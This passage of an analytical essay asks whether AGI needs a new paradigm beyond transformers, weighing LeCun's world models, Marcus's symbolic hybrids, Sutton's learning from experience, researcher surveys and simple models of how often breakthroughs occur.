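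FutureSearch, a forecasting site, points out that the language model in this comparison was not a leading one and that the measure is not a recognised benchmark. AMI has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AMI vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase". The published work shows that JEPAs can plan, that hierarchy helps and that the approach scales, but not yet that JEPAs acquire more common sense than systems trained in other ways.

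The best reply to LeCun is that a system may form a world model without being designed to. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to predict and plan in them, and AI companies already train their models on images and video as well as text. But those games are much smaller and tidier than the environments LeCun's argument concerns. Robots that can do ordinary housework would do more to settle this dispute than another test on a screen, whichever method produced them.

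### Marcus and the need for symbols

Gary Marcus reaches a similar conclusion, but he argues that neural networks learn the patterns in their examples without reliably learning the rules behind them. In the 1990s he trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, the networks tended to answer 1110.

The training formula explains why. The rate of change of the error with respect to a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so for a weight *w* attached to the last digit *x*,

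∂*L*/∂*w* = (error passed back) × *x* = 0

in every training example, because *x* is always 0. The weight never moves from its random starting value, and the network learns nothing about what to do when the last digit is 1. A person would see at once that the rule is "copy the input", whatever the input happens to be.

This proof applies to simple networks in which every position has its own weights. A transformer uses the same weights at all positions and can copy a made-up word absent from its training text. But similar failures have occurred in larger systems. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study in which models for controlling robots solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of rings between pegs without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. A few lines of code solve it for any number of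 rings, but the models failed as the number of rings grew.

Marcus's remedy is a neurosymbolic hybrid, in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical programs handle planning and reasoning. The Tufts hybrid did better than the purely neural models. Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, building a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that explain the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. It solved 13.33% of a public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and the 2026 winner scored far higher than the combination, but the experiment still shows that explicit rules can solve some of these puzzles very cheaply.

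Evidence from OpenAI showed that GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the release, Marcus (2026) said he found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models.

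Marcus has argued that solving new problems takes explicit symbols and that engineers have to build the machinery for them into the system. The notes support him on the importance of symbols, but they are evidence against the need for special machinery, because the model appears to have written them the same way it writes any other text. Still, outsiders can't rule out a special symbolic component, and Marcus himself complains that we don't know much about how the system works.

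A defender of Marcus could answer that a language model with access to ordinary software is already a hybrid. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and moving guards. It also checked its predictions against what happened in the game. But by this definition, companies adopted Marcus's remedy by giving existing models a code interpreter, without needing a new architecture.

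Marcus calls his post very tentative. He wants to know how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had accomplished any of them when GPT-6 Astra appeared. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list. AI now looks close to learning almost any new video game within hours and to translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. We would learn little about symbols from success or failure at other tasks on the list, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

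### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. When it gives bad advice, nothing that happens afterwards corrects it, so in his view it has no real goal and no way to determine whether it was right.

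In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that AI agents should learn over long periods by acting on their surroundings. The agents' rewards should come from measured results, such as a patient's blood pressure or a student's exam score, instead of from human opinion. As an early success, they cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the approach.

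AlphaProof also supports the reply to this argument, because it contained a pretrained language model. Reasoning models combine human text with trial and error in the same way, on a larger scale. Sutton may be right about the value of experience, but so far it has been most productive as an addition to pretraining rather than a replacement for it.

But both kinds of training normally stop before anyone uses the model. In continual learning, the weights would keep changing during use. This is difficult because new training tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and because networks can gradually lose the ability to learn at all. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the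 two-thousandth, about as low as a single-layer network's. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely prevented the decline, but the experiments used small networks and simple tasks.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that language models can't make up for this deficit. In "Foom & Doom" (2025) he points out that people invented language, farming and science with nobody to imitate. Somebody who works on a new subject for years ends up with ideas they couldn't have had at the start, because their brain has changed. Byrnes expects that AI will need a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, and that a fairly small group could discover it.

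The usual reply is that a model can keep notes, look up earlier work and use tools it has made, and that its developer can train the next version on the results. Patel gave the best-known answer to this reply in 2025. He compared this approach to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at their first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He argued that no student would learn to play this way, since much of the skill can't be put into words.

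Notes have turned out to be more useful than the analogy suggests. Much of human science also accumulates in writing, and GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games without changing its weights. The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to describe, such as physical ones. LeCun and colleagues at New York University have also been working on this problem. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot's world model adapt during planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected.

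### Sample efficiency

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. By LeCun's figures, a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ words, 200,000 times as many. François Chollet thinks this gap matters for more than cost, because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills ("On the Measure of Intelligence", 2019). In his view, a chess program that has played a billion games is skilled but not intelligent, since enough practice can produce skill in almost anything.

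Chollet's remedy resembles Marcus's. A person who understands a puzzle has in effect found a short program for it, and a short program can be correct after two or three examples because it is unlikely to fit them by accident. Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Chollet wants neural networks to suggest where to look. He co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop the idea, and Envisioning's *Ghost Writer in the Machine* points to his talk on "symbolic descent" and why larger models won't be enough.

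One reply is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining might correspond to evolution and childhood together. This can only be part of the answer, because the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing to do with the brain. That space could hardly hold much knowledge of sofas and letterboxes, but it could hold a very good learning rule, which is what Chollet and Byrnes say machines lack.

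A better reply distinguishes the data a model needs for all of its training from the data it needs to learn one more task. Training takes an enormous amount but only has to be done once, and the amount needed for a new task has fallen sharply. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish its games. Yet GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did. A system can therefore use data very inefficiently in training and still learn a new game in fewer actions than a person. By Chollet's definition, this doesn't settle how intelligent the system is, because its earlier experience counts too, but someone who only wants the new skill may not care.

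### The search for a successor to the transformer

Llion Jones, who helped to invent the transformer and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI in Tokyo, argues that the transformer's success has destroyed the kind of research freedom that produced it. In September 2026, his company announced a group whose members can pursue speculative ideas without pressure to raise benchmark scores (Sakana AI, 2026).

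Sakana AI argues mostly by analogy with biology. It says that brains learn continuously, need much less data and use little energy, so other routes to intelligence must exist, and that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. But aeroplanes work very differently from birds, and that doesn't mean aviation needs flapping wings. The comparison with the brain proves that much better efficiency is possible, but not that current methods will fail to reach AGI. Sakana AI accepts that current methods might reach AGI and says that it would want more efficient systems even then.

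Sakana AI's projects vary widely in how far they depart from current practice. The Continuous Thought Machine gives each artificial neuron its own internal processing and represents information partly by which neurons are active in sync. Another project replaces backpropagation with predictive coding, in which each layer adjusts its weights using only local information. Sakana AI reports training networks of up to 1,000 layers this way. This would change the training loop itself, which deep learning has kept since before 2012. A third project, with Nvidia, only makes transformers faster by skipping units that contribute nothing.

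None of these has replaced the transformer at large scale, and a new design might well look worse at first. The LSTM and the transformer were about equal in very small experiments, so a poor early result is weak evidence for or against an idea. Chip design also favours existing methods, as Sara Hooker argued.

Investors have nevertheless invested heavily in possible successors. IBM reports that World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised a further $1 billion. Some founders come from language modelling. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, who felt in his eighth year of studying language models that he was reaching a dead end. The founders disagree about what should come next. World Labs generates explorable three-dimensional scenes, whereas LeCun insists that a world model should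 not be a video generator or a simulator. Google DeepMind also has several world-model programmes, so if one of these ideas works, the company that benefits may already sell language models.

### The case that current methods will be enough

The essay that opponents of a further shift quote most often is Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs won by searching deeply, not by imitating how grandmasters think, and hand-built knowledge also lost out in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge helps in the short run and satisfies the researcher, but holds back progress in the long run.

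Sutton's lesson counts most directly against Marcus, who proposes the kind of planners and rules that Sutton advises against. It counts less against LeCun, because a JEPA learns its representations from data. It is not a defence of the transformer in particular, because a new method that made better use of computing would also fit the lesson, as the transformer did when it displaced the LSTM.

Sutton himself doesn't think the lesson favours language models. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text people have written. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and then lose to systems that learn from experience. Critics can reply that reasoning models already learn from their own attempts, so the supply of human text limits language models less than it did.

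Some past predictions that current methods would fail have proved wrong, which is a further reason for confidence in these methods. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a vastly larger GPT would never learn this. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly a year later, although by then people had discussed the example widely online. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models quickly got right most of the questions that Marcus had listed as failures. Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely but the underlying problem remained.

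ARC-AGI-3 repeated the pattern within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games in which both models scored below 1%. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. This seemed to be good evidence for LeCun and Marcus. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still described the next model's score as scandalously bad, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test.

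These cases show that failing at a task is poor evidence of a permanent limit. They don't rule out a limit, though, because critics choose examples that current models get wrong, and developers then have a strong incentive to fix those examples first. A prediction about a whole class of tasks, such as housework in an unfamiliar home, is harder to disprove by fixing individual examples.

Mathematics is the strongest example of AI passing a supposed limit, because people believed it required original thought. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026. One is a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns which kinds of problem quantum computers can solve much faster than ordinary ones. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts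 at once. The models could not have copied these results from people, because no person had found them.

So the claim that a language model can only recombine what people already know is no longer tenable. Narrower claims about the limits of these models are still tenable. Mathematics suits these models because a computer can check a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward, and because mathematicians write nearly everything down. LeCun had already accepted in his lecture that AI can win the mathematical olympiad. He objects that the same systems can't clear the table, and proving more theorems doesn't answer that objection.

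### Evolution or shift?

A good part of the disagreement is over what counts as a paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human data, training it further, and then using it with its weights frozen. They report a fairly broad consensus that this is not enough for human-level AGI. But they class most of the missing pieces, including continual learning, much longer memory and better decisions in interactive settings, as evolutions of the paradigm. They reserve "shift" for more dramatic changes, such as entirely new architectures or ways of training.

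The table sorts the proposals by what they would preserve and what they would replace.

| Proposal | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Transformers and backpropagation | What the network predicts, and planning by search |
| Neurosymbolic hybrid | Neural networks for recognising patterns | A separate program plans and reasons |
| Continual learning | Usually the network | The weights keep changing during use |
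| Program search | Neural networks that suggest programs | The result of learning is a program |
| Predictive coding | Layers of units with weights | How training adjusts the weights |

Only predictive coding is clearly a new way of training under the definition. JEPA is harder to place because Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift but later discuss robust internal world models as part of the paradigm's evolution. They also count new architectures that need less computation than the transformer on long texts as evolution. Their criterion is partly social, since an evolution is something that a large community is already working on with leading models. An idea that counts as a shift while few people believe in it could therefore become an evolution once the big companies adopt it.

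Someone who says AI needs a new paradigm because it can't learn on the job may therefore expect the same future as someone who says the current paradigm will succeed once companies add continual learning. The substantive question is whether developers can add the missing abilities to a pretrained transformer or must start again with something else. Sutton, Byrnes and LeCun think developers will have to start again, while Genewein and colleagues expect much of the progress to come from additions. If the first systems that learn lasting skills on the job contain a pretrained language model, the optimists about current methods will have been right, even if people call the result a new paradigm.

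Whether a further shift is needed also depends on the goal. Everyday common sense in words did not require a successor to the transformer, but physical common sense might, since neither the JEPAs nor the models that imitate demonstrations have come close to a child's competence in published tests on real robots.

Whether AGI needs another paradigm shift depends largely on how AGI is defined. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", while ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI. LeCun thinks the term makes no sense because human intelligence is itself specialised. If AGI must be able to do a job that takes months to learn, it needs some form of continual learning by definition, but extensive notes and frequent retraining might provide that. If it must also do a plumber's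 work, achieving it requires solving the open problems in robotics.

The argument for a new approach is most convincing on efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses to play one of its games costs 0.067 cents. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for at most 110 games, or at least $170 each. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the model's price also covers chips, buildings and profit, while the human figure covers only electricity. The test players were paid about $13 per game. Even so, the gap is so large that a much cheaper way of learning and reasoning must be physically possible. Ordinary improvements to chips and transformers could close part of it, and a successor that closed the rest would be worth having even if it could do nothing new.

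## Predicting a shift: past foresight, surveys and estimates of timing

A much more efficient way of learning may be physically possible, but we can't infer from that when somebody will find it. The events of 2012 and 2017 are a modest test of how well people can foresee such discoveries, because some of those involved had written down what they expected.

### Who expected neural networks to win

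Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had one of the most explicit schedules. In "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?" (1998) he started from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion he thought a computer could match with about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied:

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

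He expected cheap machines of this speed in the 2020s. The fastest gaming card of 2022 performed about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, so his hardware forecast was very good. His forecast of what machines would do with that speed was less accurate. In his book *Robot* (1999), he predicted that they would reach the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040, with abstract reasoning coming last. But in 2026 AI was proving new theorems while robots still struggled with housework.

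Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also argued from exponential growth in computing power and data. On the last day of 2011, nine months before AlexNet won, he repeated a forecast of human-level AI on his blog, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed. DeepMind's Gato, a transformer that could chat, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022, though it was about two years late and lacked hearing. Legg was right about the direction of progress, but his forecast did not depend on any particular kind of network.

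The people who did bet on a particular method had other reasons. Hinton and LeCun worked on neural networks for decades, largely because the brain seemed to prove that learning by adjusting connections could work. Sutskever gave a more specific argument in a 2020 interview with Lex Fridman. A neuron can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, yet a person can recognise an object in that time. The brain must therefore need only about ten sequential steps, so a network of about ten layers should also be able to recognise objects if someone could train it on enough examples. AlexNet had eight layers. Sutskever gave this account eight years after AlexNet won, so hindsight may have made it neater, but he had also backed the idea at the time by helping to enter the contest.

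According to Bao and colleagues, mainstream machine learning researchers largely did not anticipate the shift to deep learning because they thought deep networks were computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. In a 2017 prologue, the Toronto team recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

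Most stubborn minorities are wrong, so persistence is weak evidence that a researcher is right. Douglas Lenat was as persistent with Cyc as Hinton was with neural networks, and he also had a reasoned account of why it would work. We remember Hinton's persistence as foresight because his method won. Persistence also didn't help predict timing, since it took more than twenty years for the networks of the late 1980s to have enough data and computing power.

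A small bet shows the same difficulty in predicting timing, on a shorter timescale. In September 2014, the vision researcher Alexei Efros wagered a gelato that within a year, a system pretrained without human labels would match the best object detector, which had learned from ImageNet's labels. He lost, but systems of the kind he had in mind did catch up around 2019, about four years after his deadline.

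### What people expected of the transformer

LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton came close to describing the transformer two years early. In their 2015 *Nature* review "Deep learning", they expected learning without labels to become far more important and systems for reading text to improve greatly by learning to attend to one part at a time. Both ideas became main ingredients of GPT-3. However, they expected the text systems to be recurrent networks, and the transformer removed recurrence.

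The transformer's inventors hoped it would be useful beyond translation. They said they planned to try it on images, audio and video, and in the same week most of them co-authored another paper, "One Model To Learn Them All", about a single network trained on pictures, speech and text together. In a 2024 article in *Wired*, Ashish Vaswani recalled a strong hunch that they had found something more general. In the same article, Niki Parmar, another of the inventors, remembered that one of three conference reviews of the transformer paper was very enthusiastic and another said it was OK.

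Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that his team saw the day after the transformer paper appeared that the architecture solved the problems they were having with recurrent networks. They knew what they needed because they had already been training a recurrent network to predict the next character of text. Hinton, who had expected the shift to deep learning for decades, was already calling for another shift when the one to transformers had just begun. In September 2017, three months after the paper appeared, he told Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that the field might have to throw it all away and start again.

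Surveys don't show much excitement either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey, taken a year after BERT, of machine learning researchers who had answered similar questions in 2016. Their combined forecast for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Either they hadn't heard what the transformer could do or they didn't think it mattered for that goal.

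The best forecasts from before 2012 were about progress in general and were based on hardware trends. Forecasts about methods came from people already working on them and rarely had useful dates. A trend in computing power can continue through a change of method, so it is easier to extrapolate than the method. But Moravec could not have predicted from a hardware trend alone that attention would replace recurrence.

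### Surveys of researchers

In the survey that critics of current methods cite most often, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), whose 24 researchers began work in summer 2024. Of the 475 survey respondents, about two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate laboratory. About a fifth were students.

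Respondents chose which topics to answer, which weakens the sample. Just over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about robots. The 76% is therefore a share of those who chose to give an opinion on AGI, and they may differ from the other members of an association that has always included many researchers from outside deep learning. In the reasoning section, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, where language models wrote the proofs and symbolic software mostly checked them.

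The wording matters more, because the question covered all current approaches and was only about scaling them up. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a judgment on language models. Someone who expects a large transformer with better memory and continual learning to succeed could consistently answer "very unlikely". Genewein and colleagues would call those additions an evolution of the current paradigm, so the 76% is evidence that researchers think something is missing, but not that they expect a shift.

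Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task have changed a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, before reasoning models existed.

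A thirteen-year shift in one year suggests that these estimates are unreliable, and the answers to another question in the same survey support this. Respondents put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to outperform people at every task. They seem to have given very different answers to nearly the same question, since an occupation is made up of tasks and the survey told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey had told respondents to disregard that.

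Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, taken in April and May 2026, of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). AGI here means a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters' 50% date was slightly earlier, 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

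These dates are surprisingly late, and the panel has been too cautious on shorter-term questions. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In an earlier round, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch soon after that round, although the problems change over time and later batches could be harder.

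Accuracy about the next year doesn't show who is right about the next twenty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups did about equally well on 2025. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about whether progress on those tests leads to AGI. Sarma and colleagues found such disagreement even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

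### How many breakthroughs leading figures expect

Few surveys ask how many discoveries are still missing, but several prominent researchers and executives have given a number or something close to one.

| Person | What is missing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (December 2025 and January 2026) | Probably one or two big breakthroughs | AGI about as likely as not by 2030 |
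| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (November 2025) | A way to generalise as reliably as people do | A system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta (January 2025) | Architectures with world models | Language models lose their central place in 3 to 5 years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (February 2026) | Nothing fundamental | Perhaps 1 to 3 years, and 90% likely within 10 |
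| Sam Altman, OpenAI (January 2025) | Nothing fundamental, since OpenAI "know[s] how to build AGI" | No date given |

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. Amodei told Patel that he still held the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he had written down around 2017. Under this hypothesis, clever new methods matter much less than computing power, plentiful and varied data, enough training and a goal that one can keep scaling. If he remembers the document correctly, it forecast the following years better than most predictions about architectures did.

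LeCun's prediction is the only one in the table about a paradigm shift itself, and it has a deadline of January 2030. He doesn't think the new architectures will bring human-level intelligence immediately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying AGI will take "years, if not decades", and lists Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, as expecting it to take many decades.

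Most of these statements predate the models of late 2026, and some of the speakers have since sounded more confident. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Altman thought "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point when machines begin to speed up their own development. Hassabis placed us in its foothills. In these remarks, neither man said how many breakthroughs remain.

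The speakers' forecasts match their interests fairly closely. Amodei and Altman raise money to scale current methods, while Sutskever and LeCun have founded companies to look for something else. Their interests may have shaped their forecasts, or they may have founded companies that fit what they already believed, as people tend to do. Either way, the statements are weak evidence. Hassabis's estimate is more interesting because his company both scales current methods and looks for new ones.

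### Estimating the rate from past discoveries

One could ignore opinions and count. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published an insight-based model of AI timelines. It starts from a list of discoveries that mattered for AI, with their dates, and assumes that further ones will arrive at a steady rate. It then needs an estimate of how much of the list is complete. If people have found a share *q* of the necessary insights in *T* years, the rest will take

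*T* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If 70 years of research have produced 80% of the insights needed, 17.5 years remain. If they have produced half, 70 years remain, and if they have produced 95%, less than four. We know *T*, the years of research so far, but the answer depends almost entirely on *q*, the share of insights already found, which nobody can measure. A list of past insights also tends to leave out recent ones, because it takes time to find out which ones mattered.

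Tom Davidson tried to do without a list in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe who knows only that AI research began in 1956 and has not yet produced AGI. Each year counts as a trial. Let *p* be the chance one would have given the first year of succeeding. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

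*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

Each failure slightly lowers the estimate for the following year. Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals of science and technology, and preferred a value of 1/300. For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, this gives a probability of 16 / (64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. He also counted trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computing, both of which had grown quickly, instead of by years, and arrived at about 8% overall.

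This formula suits an event that has never happened. Paradigm shifts have happened, at least on some counts, so the simplest model for them is a constant rate, like that of calls arriving at a switchboard. If *k* shifts occurred in *T* years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−*kt*/*T*)

If there have been two shifts in the 70 years since 1956, then *kt*/*T* for a five-year period is 2 × 5 / 70, or 0.143, which gives a 13% chance of a shift in that period. The table shows the chance under other ways of counting.

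| Shifts counted | Counting from | Number and years | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only | 1956 | 1 in 70 | 7% |
| Deep learning, transformer | 1956 | 2 in 70 | 13% |
| Deep learning, transformer, reasoning models | 1956 | 3 in 70 | 19% |
| Transformer | 2012 | 1 in 14 | 30% |
| Transformer, reasoning models | 2012 | 2 in 14 | 51% |
| Transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, reasoning models | 2010 | 3 in 16 | 61% |

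The first row uses Kai-Fu Lee's count. The last row uses the list of landmarks from Astral Codex Ten, where Scott Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010.

We can't choose between 7% and 61% by arithmetic alone. Counting from 1956 makes the rate look low because it includes decades when computers were too slow for any of these methods. The rate looks high if we count from 2012, because we leave out the long quiet period knowing that it ended. A count that starts with the 2012 shift must also exclude that shift, since the choice of start date guarantees its presence. Including it raises the estimate from 30% to 51%.

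Even if it were clear which events count as shifts, there are too few to estimate their rate precisely. If there were two in 70 years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate implies a 2% to 40% chance of another within five years. If there was one in 14 years, the range is 1% to 86%.

The constant rate is also doubtful. If research effort has long doubled every five years, the next five years will contain as much effort as the whole history of the field. If all the effort so far produced two shifts, we should expect about two more by 2031, with an 86% chance of at least one. But each new shift may take more effort than the last because people find the easy ideas first. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, which would restore the constant rate, but two or three events are far too few to check this.

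The response to the transformer was slow, so a count of important shifts made in 2019 might well have left it out. Today's count may be missing something from the past two years for the same reason, and also because laboratories publish fewer details than Google did in 2017.

### Does needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In the same essay, Alexander argues against inferring from "language models can never be AGI" that "AGI is too far off to worry about". He accepts the premise for the sake of argument and asks how much would have to change. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree in which a future AGI and today's chatbots share an ancestor. On LeCun's view, both descend from deep learning but split at language models. On Marcus's view, AGI would combine deep learning with something else. Hardly anyone thinks the two split before neural networks.

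For the timing he uses Lindy's law, the rule mentioned earlier by which the wait equals the time since the last event. The rule amounts to Davidson's formula without the term for the first trial:

*m* / (*n* + *m*)

Nine years after the transformer, the chance of a comparable advance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. Sixteen years after deep learning, dated here to 2010, the chance of an advance on that scale within five years is 5 / (16 + 5), or 24%. Alexander concludes that even people who insist AI needs a new paradigm should take the next three to five years seriously.

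That conclusion follows from the rule. But when he then remarks that three to five years is about as long as believers in language models expect to wait, he is comparing their central estimate with his one-in-four case. By the same rule, the even-odds dates are 2035 and 2042. The 25% chance should matter to someone planning for dangerous possibilities, but it is still reasonable to say that a missing paradigm would probably mean a delay.

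The rule's record is mixed. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1990, the rule would have put the even-odds date at 2013, only three years late. In 1970, it would have put it at 1973, 37 years too early.

The calculation also assumes that one more shift is enough. At a rate of one in 14 years, the chance of at least one within five years is 30%, but the chance of at least two is 5%. The probability therefore depends heavily on which end of Hassabis's "one or two" is right. Steven Byrnes expects AI to need a different learning algorithm, but he doesn't expect a comfortable delay, because he thinks such an algorithm would need little computing power to become very capable.

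Alexander also argues, independently of the rule, that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory could train a new kind of system at full size almost immediately. Laboratories have no reason to take that risk while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress would resume where it stopped.

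This may be too optimistic about the proposals. Nobody has shown that predictive coding or program search improves with scale as the transformer does. A method that learns from robots would need robot data, and laboratories have far less of that than text. Chips designed around transformers might not suit it either. Finding out which proposal works could take years, as it did with neural networks, or it could go quickly because so many people would be working on it with so many machines.

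Genewein and colleagues agree that a true shift is most likely to come when people reach the limit of what they can achieve by evolving current methods. But they call it "near impossible" to predict such shifts and their effects, so their report concentrates on evolutions of the current paradigm. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the report, has forecast AGI for 2028 for well over a decade. His forecast is compatible with the report's position because it has always rested on computing power and data.

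The older methods were still improving in both 2012 and 2017, which weakens the idea that shifts come when a method stalls. Reasoning models fit that idea better, since they arrived while OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining. If 2012 and 2017 are the better guide, another shift could come while language models are still improving steadily.

### Will AI systems find the next shift sooner?

All the estimates based on counting assume that people do the searching, an assumption that is becoming less accurate. According to Axios, Anthropic thinks Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use an automated research system first on its own AI architectures. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

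Automated searches for better architectures have produced modest results over the years. In 2019 a Google team started from the transformer and used an evolutionary program to vary its parts. The "Evolved Transformer" matched the translation quality of the original big model with 37.6% fewer parameters. But people had chosen the building blocks and the starting point, so the program could hardly have produced something as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM.

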